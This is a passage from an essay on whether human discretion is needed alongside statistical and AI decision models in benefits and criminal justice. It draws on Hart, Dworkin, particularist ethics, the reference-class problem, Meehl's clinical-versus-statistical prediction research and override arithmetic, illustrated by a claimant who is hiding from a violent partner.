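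Hart wanted fresh judgement only in some areas of law. A rule against killing works well because very few circumstances, such as self-defence, change anyone's view of a killing, and lawyers can describe them fairly simply. The precautions needed against accidents vary much more, so courts ask whether someone took reasonable care. How much a fixed rule will miss therefore depends on the subject.

The American lawyer Lon Fuller thought Hart had understated the difficulty. In Fuller's *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), some patriotic citizens want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, in the park as a war memorial. Anyone would call the truck a vehicle, but as Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Ruth's case is similar. The address on her claim was false in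 any ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether the repayment rule was ever meant for someone in hiding.

Ronald Dworkin, another American legal philosopher, denied that judges have a free choice when the rules run out. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. For Dworkin, a rule either applies to a case or doesn't, whereas a principle has weight and a judge has to balance it against other principles. His later book *Law's Empire* (1986) calls the judge's aim integrity, which means looking for the principles that best fit and justify the community's past legal decisions taken together, and deciding the new case by them. An official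 who excuses Ruth would then be recognising that the principle behind existing waivers already covers her. That principle may be that the state should not penalise people for protecting themselves from violence.

If Hart is right about hard cases, neither a lawyer nor a learning algorithm can extract the answer from past decisions, because they do not contain it. If Dworkin is right, past decisions contain much of what someone needs to find the answer, but that person still has to argue about which principles justify those decisions.

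### Whether moral judgement needs principles at all

Aristotle, Hart and Dworkin were discussing law. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, makes the broader claim that nobody can codify what a good person knows about how to live. A kind person cannot always follow the rule "avoid hurting people's feelings", because sometimes the important fact is that another person has a right to something. McDowell argues that however carefully someone drew up a code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike even that person as wrong. They need not have changed their mind, because the code never captured what they thought. In his view, good people act well because they notice which fact matters. For example, someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend sees the friend's trouble as the important fact.

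McDowell argues that people can judge consistently without following even an unstated rule, though many assume otherwise. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that this is the same procedure as before. Nothing in the earlier answers ruled that out. McDowell concludes that people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and that the idea of an inner mechanism keeping them consistent is a myth. Since even arithmetic rests on this shared sense, he sees no reason to distrust moral judgement for relying on it too.

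Jonathan Dancy, the leading moral particularist, thinks a good moral judge does not depend on principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he bases this on what he calls the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know that a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but Dancy thinks that does not make the act any better.

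Dancy distinguishes a reason to act from the conditions that allow it to be a reason. If I promised to do something, my promise is the reason to do it, and the fact that nobody forced me to promise only allows the promise to count. An opponent could try to rescue a principle by adding its exceptions, so that my reason becomes "I promised, the act is not immoral, and nobody forced me to promise". Dancy replies that this confuses the reason with its conditions. Even a complete list of conditions would only guarantee that a reason was present, and he sees no need for such a guarantee.

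### From rules to trained models

None of these writers was discussing statistical decision models, but a critic of such models could build an argument on their work:

1. No finite set of rules captures every reason that can bear on a decision about a person.
2. A statistical decision model can respond only to reasons that a finite set of rules captures.
3. So any such model will miss some reasons.
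4. An official with discretion can respond to reasons that no rule lists.
5. So an official should keep the power to depart from the model.

The argument works quite well against hand-written software. But the second premise is false of a trained model if "rule" means what it meant to Aristotle and Hart, something one person can write down and another can follow. Developers do not write out what a trained model responds to, and often cannot say afterwards what it responds to. The critic could widen "rule" to cover any finite procedure, including one made up of billions of numbers in a neural network. The second premise would then be true, but the first would go far beyond what Aristotle, Hart or McDowell argued for. The wider first premise would also cast doubt on the fourth, because officials have finite brains, unless brains can do something that no finite procedure can.

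Particularists also agree that people learn moral judgement from cases. McDowell's pupil learns from a few examples and some discussion of why each was the thing to do, and then goes on to new cases. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is how to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, or put the hat under the seat. A learning algorithm also has to work out which features of an example matter.

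Hart adds that the boy has help, because he already knows the kinds of things adults think important. McDowell likewise says that pupils learn against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life. A critic can therefore drop the claim about rules and argue instead that machines lack this background. That is a better objection, but a pocket calculator adds 2 correctly beyond 1,000 without sharing anybody's form of life, so in at least some fields a system can give the right answers without the background that people needed to learn them. A language model has also been trained on an enormous record of what people find cruel, reasonable or forgivable. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is enough for moral cases.

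Holism poses no special difficulty for statistical models either. Statisticians routinely deal with features whose effect depends on other features, and call this an interaction. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each missed interview cannot represent an interaction, but a decision tree can check whether the claimant was in a refuge and, if she was, treat the missed interviews differently. Dancy compares what an experienced moral judge knows to knowing the word "and". No core meaning covers both "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", yet competent speakers manage both. Language models do too, and nobody gave them a list of uses. If moral competence is like competence with "and", particularism gives no reason to think that machines cannot learn it.

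According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles, accept for the sake of argument that a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another, but hold that such changes must be regular. On their view, people could be reliably good at moral judgement only if the possible reasons, and the conditions that switch them on or off, were finite in number. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue for such regularities in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. In their example, someone judges an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise, right on learning that it saved a life, and wrong again on learning that it cost many more lives. Descriptive facts drive each change of mind, and they argue that if no pattern connected such facts with the verdicts, it would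 be hard to explain how people learn words like "wrong" from a limited number of cases. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, finds no compelling argument here and defends the view that there is no such pattern.

A benefits office does not have to wait for philosophers to settle whether moral reasons follow a pattern. A model may find a pattern if there is one, and even if there is none, people acquire moral skill from a finite number of cases, so such learning must be possible. Gilbert Harman's *Moral particularism and transduction* describes a method, transduction, in which a learner goes directly from old cases to a new one without looking for a general principle. Harman reports that statistical learning theory shows this can work better than forming a generalisation first. This defends machines that judge without principles as well as the people Harman has in mind, though he thinks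 it is hard to establish whether anyone reasons this way.

Berker (2007) argues that particularists lose any coherent idea of what a reason is if they hold that no one can state in finite terms either when a feature gives a reason or how reasons combine. This counts against a particularist who insists that the moral facts are too irregular for any finite learner. If the facts were that irregular, it would also be difficult to explain how caseworkers get better with experience.

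### Reasons that appear in no past case

Particularists have a better reply: a new case may depend on a consideration that was absent from every past case. Suppose the office moves its interviews to a video service. Ruth misses hers because her former partner still knows the password to her account and could see when she logs in. No earlier claimant missed an interview for that reason, because the office did not use the service then. A predictor trained on last year's claims would count Ruth's missed interviews like any others. The psychologist Paul Meehl gives a similar example, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the news that he has broken his leg should overrule it.

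The caseworker has never met this reason before either, but she can recognise it as a new form of an old danger, because the office already excuses people who act out of fear of violence. A language model can make the same connection if Ruth's explanation is in the file. A kind of consideration that nobody had yet thought important would be harder to recognise, and people often miss those too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Uri Leibowitz regards moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in completely new circumstances. It can also fail in familiar ones, since partners have controlled each other's money for centuries, but Australian officials have had the power to consider financial abuse behind a knowingly false statement only since December 2025.

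In *Street–Level Algorithms*, the computer scientists Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue that officials and software differ in when they can adapt to an unusual case. They borrow from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called police officers, teachers and judges "street-level bureaucrats" because their everyday decisions amount to policy. If officers never ticket drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the real limit is higher than the posted one. When an unusual case arises, these officials can reconsider what the policy means before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with great confidence, and can change only after it receives feedback that the result was wrong.

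Alkhatib and Bernstein give the example of Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed photographs of breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to decide whether a photograph counted if the baby wasn't feeding, or if the child was much older, and they worked out reasons as the cases came in. The algorithm that later took over the detection of nudity classified pictures without working out such reasons. YouTube's software denied advertising income to videos with words like "transgender" in the title, and restored it when creators deleted the word but changed nothing else. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, quality-control systems have denied workers pay for good work because the systems could not distinguish unusual answers from wrong ones. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more data would prevent such errors, because culture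 changes and the next unusual case will not be in the old data.

Their claim about timing is true of the classifiers they studied and of the predictor in Ruth's office. It is less true of a language model that is given the policy, its purpose and a description of the odd case, because the model can reason about what the policy should mean in that case before it answers. But the model will normally carry nothing over to the next claimant unless someone saves the decision or changes its instructions, whereas a caseworker who has understood Ruth's situation will probably recognise the next case like it more quickly.

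The comparison also makes officials look a little better than they are. Facebook's moderators debated a policy as a team, whereas a caseworker with forty files may not notice that a case is unusual. Alkhatib and Bernstein themselves point out that discretion can be biased. Women are less likely to ask for exceptions, for instance, so a teacher who waives a requirement for anyone who asks may end up favouring men. They propose showing people the past cases that the system treated as most similar to theirs. Ruth could look at the cases of a few anonymised claimants who had concealed a move for money, and explain how hers was different.

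### Judged by what other people did

Defenders of individual justice also object that even a model that missed no relevant fact would judge Ruth by the conduct of strangers. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, points out that cleaning up the data cannot answer this objection, because every such score is based on what other people with similar features did. Statisticians call those people the reference class. Critics say that when courts convict or sentence on this basis, they make it a "crime to belong to a reference class".

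An American drug case illustrates their concern. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight occasions, and the sentencing court estimated the total by multiplying the amount found on him by eight. The appeal judges rejected that estimate and sent the case back for a new sentence. Prosecutors then produced statistics on how much heroin officials had seized from other smugglers at the same airport. The appeal judges rejected those too, because they described drug trafficking in general rather than what Shonubi had done.

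Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, connects this reluctance with the law's picture of a person. Criminal courts treat defendants as people who form intentions, act on them and have an open future, so they ask about defendants' state of mind. Suppose ninety-nine per cent of the people at a concert sneaked in and you bought a ticket. If a court convicted you on that percentage alone, your decision to pay would have made no difference to the verdict, and you would have less reason to pay next time. Geddes recognises that this picture of a person has changed over time, since premodern courts judged people largely on their reputation and did not ask what they had intended. Geddes does not call for a ban on algorithms in court.

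The concert example is a strong argument against convicting people on statistics, but a weaker one against checking them. A steward who asks to see your ticket because many people have sneaked in does you little harm, and you can show that you paid. A letter asking Ruth to confirm her address is similar. Stopping her payments is closer to a conviction, and a visit to her old home could put her in danger before she has had a chance to explain. The strength of the complaint therefore depends on what the office does with a high score.

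Dworkin argued in 1977 that detaining someone on a prediction is unjust, however accurate the prediction, because it denies the person's claim to equal respect. Jorgensen is not convinced that merely predicting what someone will do insults them. Jorgensen also does not think people are entitled to individually tailored decisions, since statistical tools can fit a decision to a person's features more closely than a broad sentencing category does. Jorgensen instead argues from fairness that the state should not treat some people's wrongdoing as a justification for imposing extra burdens on others. On this view, authorities may use predictive tools in principle, but people must be able to find out which features count and deliberately avoid them. Any unavoidable burdens must also be fairly shared, or outweighed by benefits to the same people.

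Jorgensen writes about criminal law, but the test also gives a clear result in a benefits office. Ruth could have avoided having three addresses only by putting herself in danger. If the office counts the addresses against her, it penalises her for hiding from a violent man because other people with several addresses were overpaid. The office could fix this without a human decision-maker by removing the number of addresses from the model.

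### A class that never narrows to one person

The obvious response to the complaint about strangers is to compare Ruth with people more like her. Suppose the office has 40,000 past claims with known outcomes and narrows them by adding more details of her situation. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the share is when there are few cases.

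| Detail added | Matching claims | Overpaid | Share overpaid | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% | 9.7–10.3% |
| Recently closed a joint account | 5,000 | 750 | 15% | 14–16% |
| Three different addresses | 1,000 | 220 | 22% | 20–25% |
| Two changes of phone number, two missed interviews | 100 | 30 | 30% | 22–40% |
| Stayed in a refuge | 10 | 1 | 10% | 2–40% |
| Has a child at school | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5–70% |
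| Slept at a sister's flat first | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0–79% |
| Left home on the same date | 0 | – | – | – |

Ruth's estimated risk crosses the office's original threshold of 20 per cent four times, although nothing about her has changed. In the seventh row, the office has only one past claimant to compare her with, and in the eighth it has none. The only claim that matches Ruth's in every detail is her own, and the office does not yet know its outcome.

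More data would only postpone the problem. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 different records, about 26 times the number of claims in the office's files. Alkhatib and Bernstein make the same point about people with several uncommon traits. Each further trait makes the combination rarer, so a dataset a hundred times larger may contain only one more example.

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference-class problem. Everyone belongs to many classes, the frequencies in those classes differ, and the data alone do not determine which one to use. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If the office followed that advice, it would probably stop at the row with a hundred claims and investigate Ruth because of that row's 30 per cent rate. It would leave out the refuge because too few people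 in the files had stayed in one. A caseworker would think that absurd, because she can see without a large sample that the refuge stay explains the addresses and the missed interviews.

Real models estimate the effect of a refuge stay from everyone who has had one, instead of looking for exact matches, on the assumption that the effect is much the same for people with and without children. The estimate is steadier as a result, but it relies on claimants who are less like Ruth.

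The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that human judges are in the same position, because all judgement generalises, including the judgement that people call individual. The caseworker believes Ruth partly because other people who fled violence also hid their addresses. She trusts the letter from the refuge because such letters are usually true. Geddes compares an eyewitness who says the car in an accident was an Uber, and who is right 80 per cent of the time, with the fact that 80 per cent of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. Most people would rather hold the company liable on the witness's word. But the witness's 80 per cent is how often the witness is right in general, so the evidence that seems to be about this particular car also rests on other cases.

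Schauer's objection defeats any demand that officials judge Ruth without generalising, but it does not show that all evidence is equally good. If Ruth had never stayed in the refuge, its staff very probably would not have written to say that she had. The past claims in the office's files would be the same whatever Ruth did. The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher call evidence like the refuge's letter sensitive, because it would have been different if the facts had been different. A defender of individual justice can therefore reasonably ask the office to look for sensitive evidence before it does anything serious to a claimant, and to let her supply some. Both a caseworker and a language model could read the letter.

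### Treating like cases alike

Individual justice can also conflict with consistency. If officials decide each case on its own merits, two people in the same position may get different answers. Models are attractive partly because they give identical scores to claimants with identical records. But those claimants are alike only in what the office recorded. Ruth and a man who faked three addresses to claim twice could have the same record, and treating them alike would be consistent only with respect to the recorded data.

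*Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach 2022) develops this point with a mortgage lender whose model predicts perfectly well who will repay. A single mother has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple live in a district that lenders once refused to serve because of who lived there, and its schools are still underfunded. Another applicant presents the same credit risk but has not suffered comparable injustice. The model treats all of them alike, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think even the procedure is unfair, because the cases are morally different. They conclude that people who rely on such systems must think about which cases are really similar, and that only humans can do this.

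The example supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The lender's model treats the applicants alike because the lender uses it only to predict repayment, and someone has to decide whether past injustice should count as well. Once people have decided that it should, they could write a policy of more generous terms for applicants from those districts, and software could apply it. The example therefore shows that an accurate prediction can leave out a moral reason, but not that nobody can put the reason into a rule.

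Philosophers disagree about how much consistency a judge owes. If a judge treats two similar cases differently, someone who believes in principles may require the judge to state a principle that separates them. Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a particularist might ask only for some reason, and mentions people for whom a relevant difference is enough, even if the judge can't give a reason. That last standard may do for a person making up her own mind, but not for a public office, because a claimant who loses cannot challenge a difference that nobody can name. People also need to know where they stand before they act. Hart thought every legal system has to balance this need against the need to leave some questions open until a real case raises them.

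Dworkin's idea of integrity offers a way to combine the two. An official may depart from the letter of a rule only for a reason she is prepared to apply to others. If she excuses Ruth because fear kept her from reporting her new address, she has to excuse the next claimant who shows the same fear, or explain what is different. This is harder in an office with fifty caseworkers than for one careful judge. Unless the caseworkers see each other's decisions, the next claimant's result will depend on who handles the file, and she may have to repay everything because her caseworker was in a hurry.

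## The case that better models make human intervention redundant

If Ruth's repayment depends on which caseworker opens her file, someone who wishes her well might prefer that no caseworker could change the result. Supporters of the redundancy thesis go further and say that a good enough model makes human intervention useless or harmful. They argue that most decisions about people rest on a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or whether a claimant received too much. An official who agrees with the model adds cost without changing the result, and one who disagrees improves matters only if she is right more often than the model in the cases where they differ. A long series of studies suggests that she usually isn't. Models also keep improving, while each new official has to learn the job from the beginning.

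The thesis concerns intervention in individual cases, so its supporters can still want people to choose the target variable and build the model. The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts would sometimes do better to accept the result of "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve". They add that discovering such a formula takes some expertise.

### Clinical versus statistical prediction

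Most of the evidence comes from psychology, where researchers compare two ways of combining information. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks about the facts, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table turns the facts into a result. These facts can include subjective impressions. For example, a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" can go into an equation as a 1 or a 0.

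*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison of human and statistical prediction back to a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

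In 1943 the researcher Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and school grades alone. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

A 1941 study by Wittman is closer to present-day disputes, because its formula used the kind of impressions that psychiatrists form. It combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and examinations to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. The formula correctly predicted the outcome for 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission and 85 per cent of those who did not improve, compared with 52 and 49 per cent for the hospital's psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' observations were evidently useful,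 but they combined them poorly.

When Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula, and by William Grove and Meehl's count the clinicians had done better in none of them. Grove and four colleagues later collected every study they could find in English since the 1920s that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour, and published the full analysis in 2000. Their 136 studies ranged from medical diagnosis and parole to bankruptcies and football results. They counted a study for one side only if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. The experts had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less.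 Their training and experience made little or no difference. The researchers had hoped to find fields where experts do better, but the eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common.

These studies are at least 25 years old, and many of the formulas were simple sums, tables or regressions that a modern model could improve on. Nearly half the studies found formulas and human judgement about equally accurate, so the evidence that human judgement adds nothing is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Grove and Meehl would favour the formula in those cases because it costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. That is a good reason to cancel the conference, but only if prediction was its sole function.

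A newer or more complicated model isn't always better, either. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 variables, to assess more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The redundancy thesis holds only if the model is good enough, so buyers have to test the particular product rather than rely on seventy years of successes by other formulas.

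### Why simple sums beat experts

The American psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can predict well without the right weights. Suppose a college ranks applicants by school grades and a test score, put on a common scale, and the two correlate at 0.5. One formula counts grades twice as heavily as the test, and another counts both equally. Their totals correlate at about 0.98, so they put applicants in nearly the same order. Choosing sensible variables, and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, matters much more than fine-tuning the weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that even randomly chosen weights did as well as weights copied from experts. Optimised weights still have some advantage, and they produced the best results in Grove's analysis.

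An equation that imitates an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert, even though she may think her judgement is subtler than a weighted sum. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had rated patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality-test profiles. He fitted an equation to predict each clinician's ratings, not the patients' diagnoses. Every equation nevertheless matched the diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. The clinicians gave the test scores reasonable weights but applied them inconsistently, while the equations applied the same weights every time. The improvement was small, but by 1981 researchers had repeated the result in 15 studies.

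Practice does not necessarily make people as accurate as a model. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges whether they had been right immediately after each of 861 judgements. They still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave equal weight to four test scores.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made inconsistency the subject of their book *Noise* (2021). They use the word for what *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* quotes as "undesirable variability in judgments of the same problem". Doctors, for example, often disagree with each other about a diagnosis, and with themselves when they see the same case again. Bias is a different fault, the average error in one direction. If someone measures the total error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, then

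mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors.

Suppose a claimant received £500 too much, and three caseworkers put the figure at £300, £500 and £700. Their average is exactly right, so their bias is zero, but their mean squared error is (200² + 0² + 200²) / 3, or about 26,700. A formula that always gives £600 has no noise and a bias of £100, so its mean squared error is 10,000. By this measure the formula is much better, even though every claimant like this one would be asked to repay £100 too much. The measure treats errors for and against claimants as equally bad and ignores whether they cancel out. A claimant who complains about one caseworker may get a different answer from the next, but the formula will give her the same wrong answer. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* also reports that critics dispute how far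 algorithms remove noise.

Noise in courts is harder to measure, because judges rarely decide the same case twice. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes two warning signs that a judge cares little about the facts that ought to matter: irrelevant factors have a large influence, or a model can predict the decision before the judge has heard the case. The article applies the second idea to half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges. Decisions could also be predictable for good reasons, such as a group of applicants having strong claims. But where the hearing hardly ever changes the result, the argument that a person deserves to have an official hear her supports finding a better official or removing the official altogether.

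Some people now use the argument from noise to support using language models. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarises an article of the same name by Zoe McCallum, who argues that an AI judge knows all the law, does not decide differently at different times of day and is less biased than people. Downes replies that being judged by a machine doesn't feel right, and that people can sense countless variations in a case that they cannot name. That feeling may depend partly on how an office explains its decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found among 4,250 participants in Germany that individualised reasons largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Sarbin's counsellors could have sensed unnamed variations in their interviews, but the interviews did not make their predictions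 more accurate. However, Sarbin tested only whether they could predict grades.

### The broken leg

Grove and Meehl reject the objection that statistics do not apply to a unique person. Suppose a dictator forces a prisoner to play one game of Russian roulette but lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. The odds would matter to any sane prisoner, even though he will play only once.

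Advocates of statistical models take seriously the worry that a fact may be important enough to overrule any formula, yet so rare that nobody included it. In Meehl's broken leg case, the standard example, an equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema that night, but the news that the professor is in a hip cast makes the figure useless. Forecasters cannot dismiss such facts as too rare to matter, because there are many kinds, and together they may affect a good number of people.

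Meehl thought people believe far too often that they have found an exception like the broken leg. The cast is a good reason to abandon the equation's prediction that the professor will go to the cinema, because he is almost certainly in it and people in hip casts almost certainly don't go. But a parole board that departs from a formula because a prisoner seems remorseful may be mistaken about the remorse, and remorse may have little to do with reoffending. People also remember the times when their hunch would have corrected the formula's mistake, and forget the times when it would have spoiled a correct prediction.

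As evidence, Ruth's letter from the refuge falls somewhere between the cast and the remorse. An official can confirm by phone that she stayed there, so her stay is nearly as certain as the cast. But her stay doesn't guarantee that the office paid her the right amount. Of the ten earlier claimants in the office's files who had stayed in a refuge, one had received too much. The letter is an excellent reason not to send an investigator to her old home, but a weaker reason to believe that her payments were correct.

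Grove and Meehl also give a general argument against overrides. When an expert and a formula agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right in more than half of those cases, they would beat the formula overall. The studies show that they don't, so experts must tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula. This conclusion is a little too strong, because in the 64 studies where the two were about equally accurate, the experts must have been right in about half of the disagreements.

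### Counting overrides

The arithmetic behind this argument is simple when the decision is a yes or a no. Suppose reviewers override a model n times, and a share q of those overrides correct an error by the model. Each of these nq overrides adds a right decision, and each of the other n(1 − q) replaces a right decision with a wrong one. The number of right decisions changes by

nq − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1).

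Reviewers break even when half of their overrides correct errors and the other half introduce them. If they make 100 overrides, correcting 40 errors and introducing 60, they end up with 20 fewer right decisions than the model alone.

The formula can also be solved for q. Suppose an equation is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and an expert in 650, and they disagree in 200. Then 200(2q − 1) = −50, so q is 0.375, and the expert is right in 75 of the disagreements. But those 200 cases may combine two kinds of disagreement. In perhaps 20, the expert sees a real broken leg and is right in 18. In the other 180, the expert weighs the same facts as the equation, but inconsistently, and is right in 57. An expert who followed the equation except in those 20 cases would gain 18 right decisions and lose 2, for a total of 716, which is more than either the equation or the expert gets right alone.

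Grove and Meehl recognised this possibility in 1996, but knew of no study that had examined it. They thought that if research confirmed it, experts should learn to override a formula only on clear evidence. So two of the strongest critics of expert judgement did not think that every override does harm. Their argument counts against letting reviewers override a model whenever they like, but still allows a narrow power to act on facts that the model did not have.

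The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad. In the example of 100 overrides with q at 0.4, 20 of the 40 corrected errors might be serious ones that matter three times as much as the rest. The corrections would then be worth 20 × 3 + 20, or 80. If the 60 new errors were all ordinary, the overrides would produce a net gain of 20, even though the reviewers would still be wrong more often than right.

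That condition is important, because reviewers can make grave errors too. If grave errors have weight w, and reviewers correct G of them and introduce H, the balance is

n(2q − 1) + (w − 1)(G − H).

In the example this comes to −20 + 2(20 − H), which falls to zero if 10 of the 60 new errors are grave. A review scheme whose overrides are mostly wrong can therefore be worth having only if the reviewers prevent more grave errors than they cause. A caseworker who is good at spotting claimants in hiding might meet that test even if she lets quite a few ordinary overpayments through.

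Counting right decisions can also make reviewers look better than they are. Ruth's office first decided that a needless investigation costs £300 and a missed overpayment £1,200. Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 claims, each with a calibrated 0.3 probability of overpayment, and dismisses them all. She is right about 70 of them, so q is 0.7 and the formula gives a gain of 40 right decisions. But she has saved the office £21,000 (70 × £300) and cost it £36,000 (30 × £1,200), so by the office's own values she has made things £15,000 worse. If the office then includes the danger to people in hiding in the cost of a needless investigation, the same dismissals may be an improvement.

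Nobody can tell whether overrides help without deciding how bad each kind of error is. A supporter of the redundancy thesis can reply that once the office has decided, it can set the model's threshold to reflect that decision, as it did when it raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.7. But adjusting the threshold accounts only for dangers that appear in the record.

### A test on bail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known modern comparison. It examines judges in New York City who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the decision seemed to depend almost entirely on a prediction.

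Comparing the algorithm with judges is hard because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, and that chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose behaviour they can observe, and let the algorithm jail the 10 with the highest predicted risk. The algorithm and the strict judges have then each released 80 out of 100 similar defendants. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court, it has chosen better than the strict judges.

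The algorithm chose better than the judges. In one simulation, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. In the main analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court. The researchers also repeated Goldberg's experiment on a larger scale. They trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and releasing people according to that model worked better than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own mood, seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

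A judge could object that missed court dates were not her only concern. If she releases a risky defendant because she cares more about violent crime, or because she doesn't want to widen racial disparities in jail, the comparison would count her different aim as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measured the other aims they could think of. They found that the algorithm's decisions reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and that it could produce such gains while also reducing racial disparities. A judge who cared about any of these things would therefore have done better to follow the algorithm.

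This answers the objection for aims that appear in the data. But a judge may also release a mother because no one else can look after her children, or a man because he would lose his job after a week in jail. If either then misses a hearing, the release counts in the study as a bad prediction, though the judge may have known the risk and thought it worth taking. Such reasons could explain the whole gap only if judges had them in a great many cases and the defendants they applied to were among the riskiest. More likely, the judges often misjudged the risk, and some of their apparent mistakes were deliberate.

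### Better at what?

The main reply to the redundancy thesis starts from the point that a model can be better than a person only at the target its developers chose. Sarbin's equation was better at predicting grades, but a college may also want students who will help each other or who have had few chances. A parole board may want to be fair to prisoners who have kept their side of a bargain. If it releases such a prisoner and he offends again, the decision may still have been good even though the prediction was wrong.

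Grove and Meehl also answer a related moral complaint, that statistical prediction treats people as objects. They think a practitioner who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting their own feelings ahead of the patient's good. Caring about someone, they argue, means wanting what is good for that person, and so using the method most likely to achieve it. This argument is persuasive in a hospital, where doctor and patient both want the patient to recover, but less so in a benefits office. Predicting overpayments helps whoever wants the money back, and a more accurate prediction may do nothing for Ruth.

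The best rejoinder is that if a target is too narrow, the developers can widen it. Ruth's office could train a second model to estimate h, the probability that an investigation would expose a claimant to someone dangerous, and price that danger at £2,500 as before. It would then investigate only when

p × £1,200 ≥ (1 − p) × £300 + h × £2,500.

When p is 0.3, the left side is £360 and the first term on the right is £210, so the office should leave the claim alone if h exceeds 150 / 2,500, or 6 per cent. A caseworker who insists that the first model overlooked something important therefore helps improve the system for every later claimant, including those whose own caseworkers would never have noticed the omission. But the office needs records of past harm to estimate h, and an office that never thought about the danger probably didn't keep any.

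Supporters of the thesis add that the aims people pursue in place of the official target are often unstated, and sometimes bad. An official who says she "considered the whole person" may have been influenced by an accent. When a model has a target variable and a threshold, outsiders can read them and object, whereas a caseworker may not know her own reasons. This is a strong argument against letting officials pursue private aims in secret. It is weaker against an official who must write down her reason and apply it to the next claimant as well. An office can also hide a bad aim in a model by choosing a convenient target or refusing to publish it.

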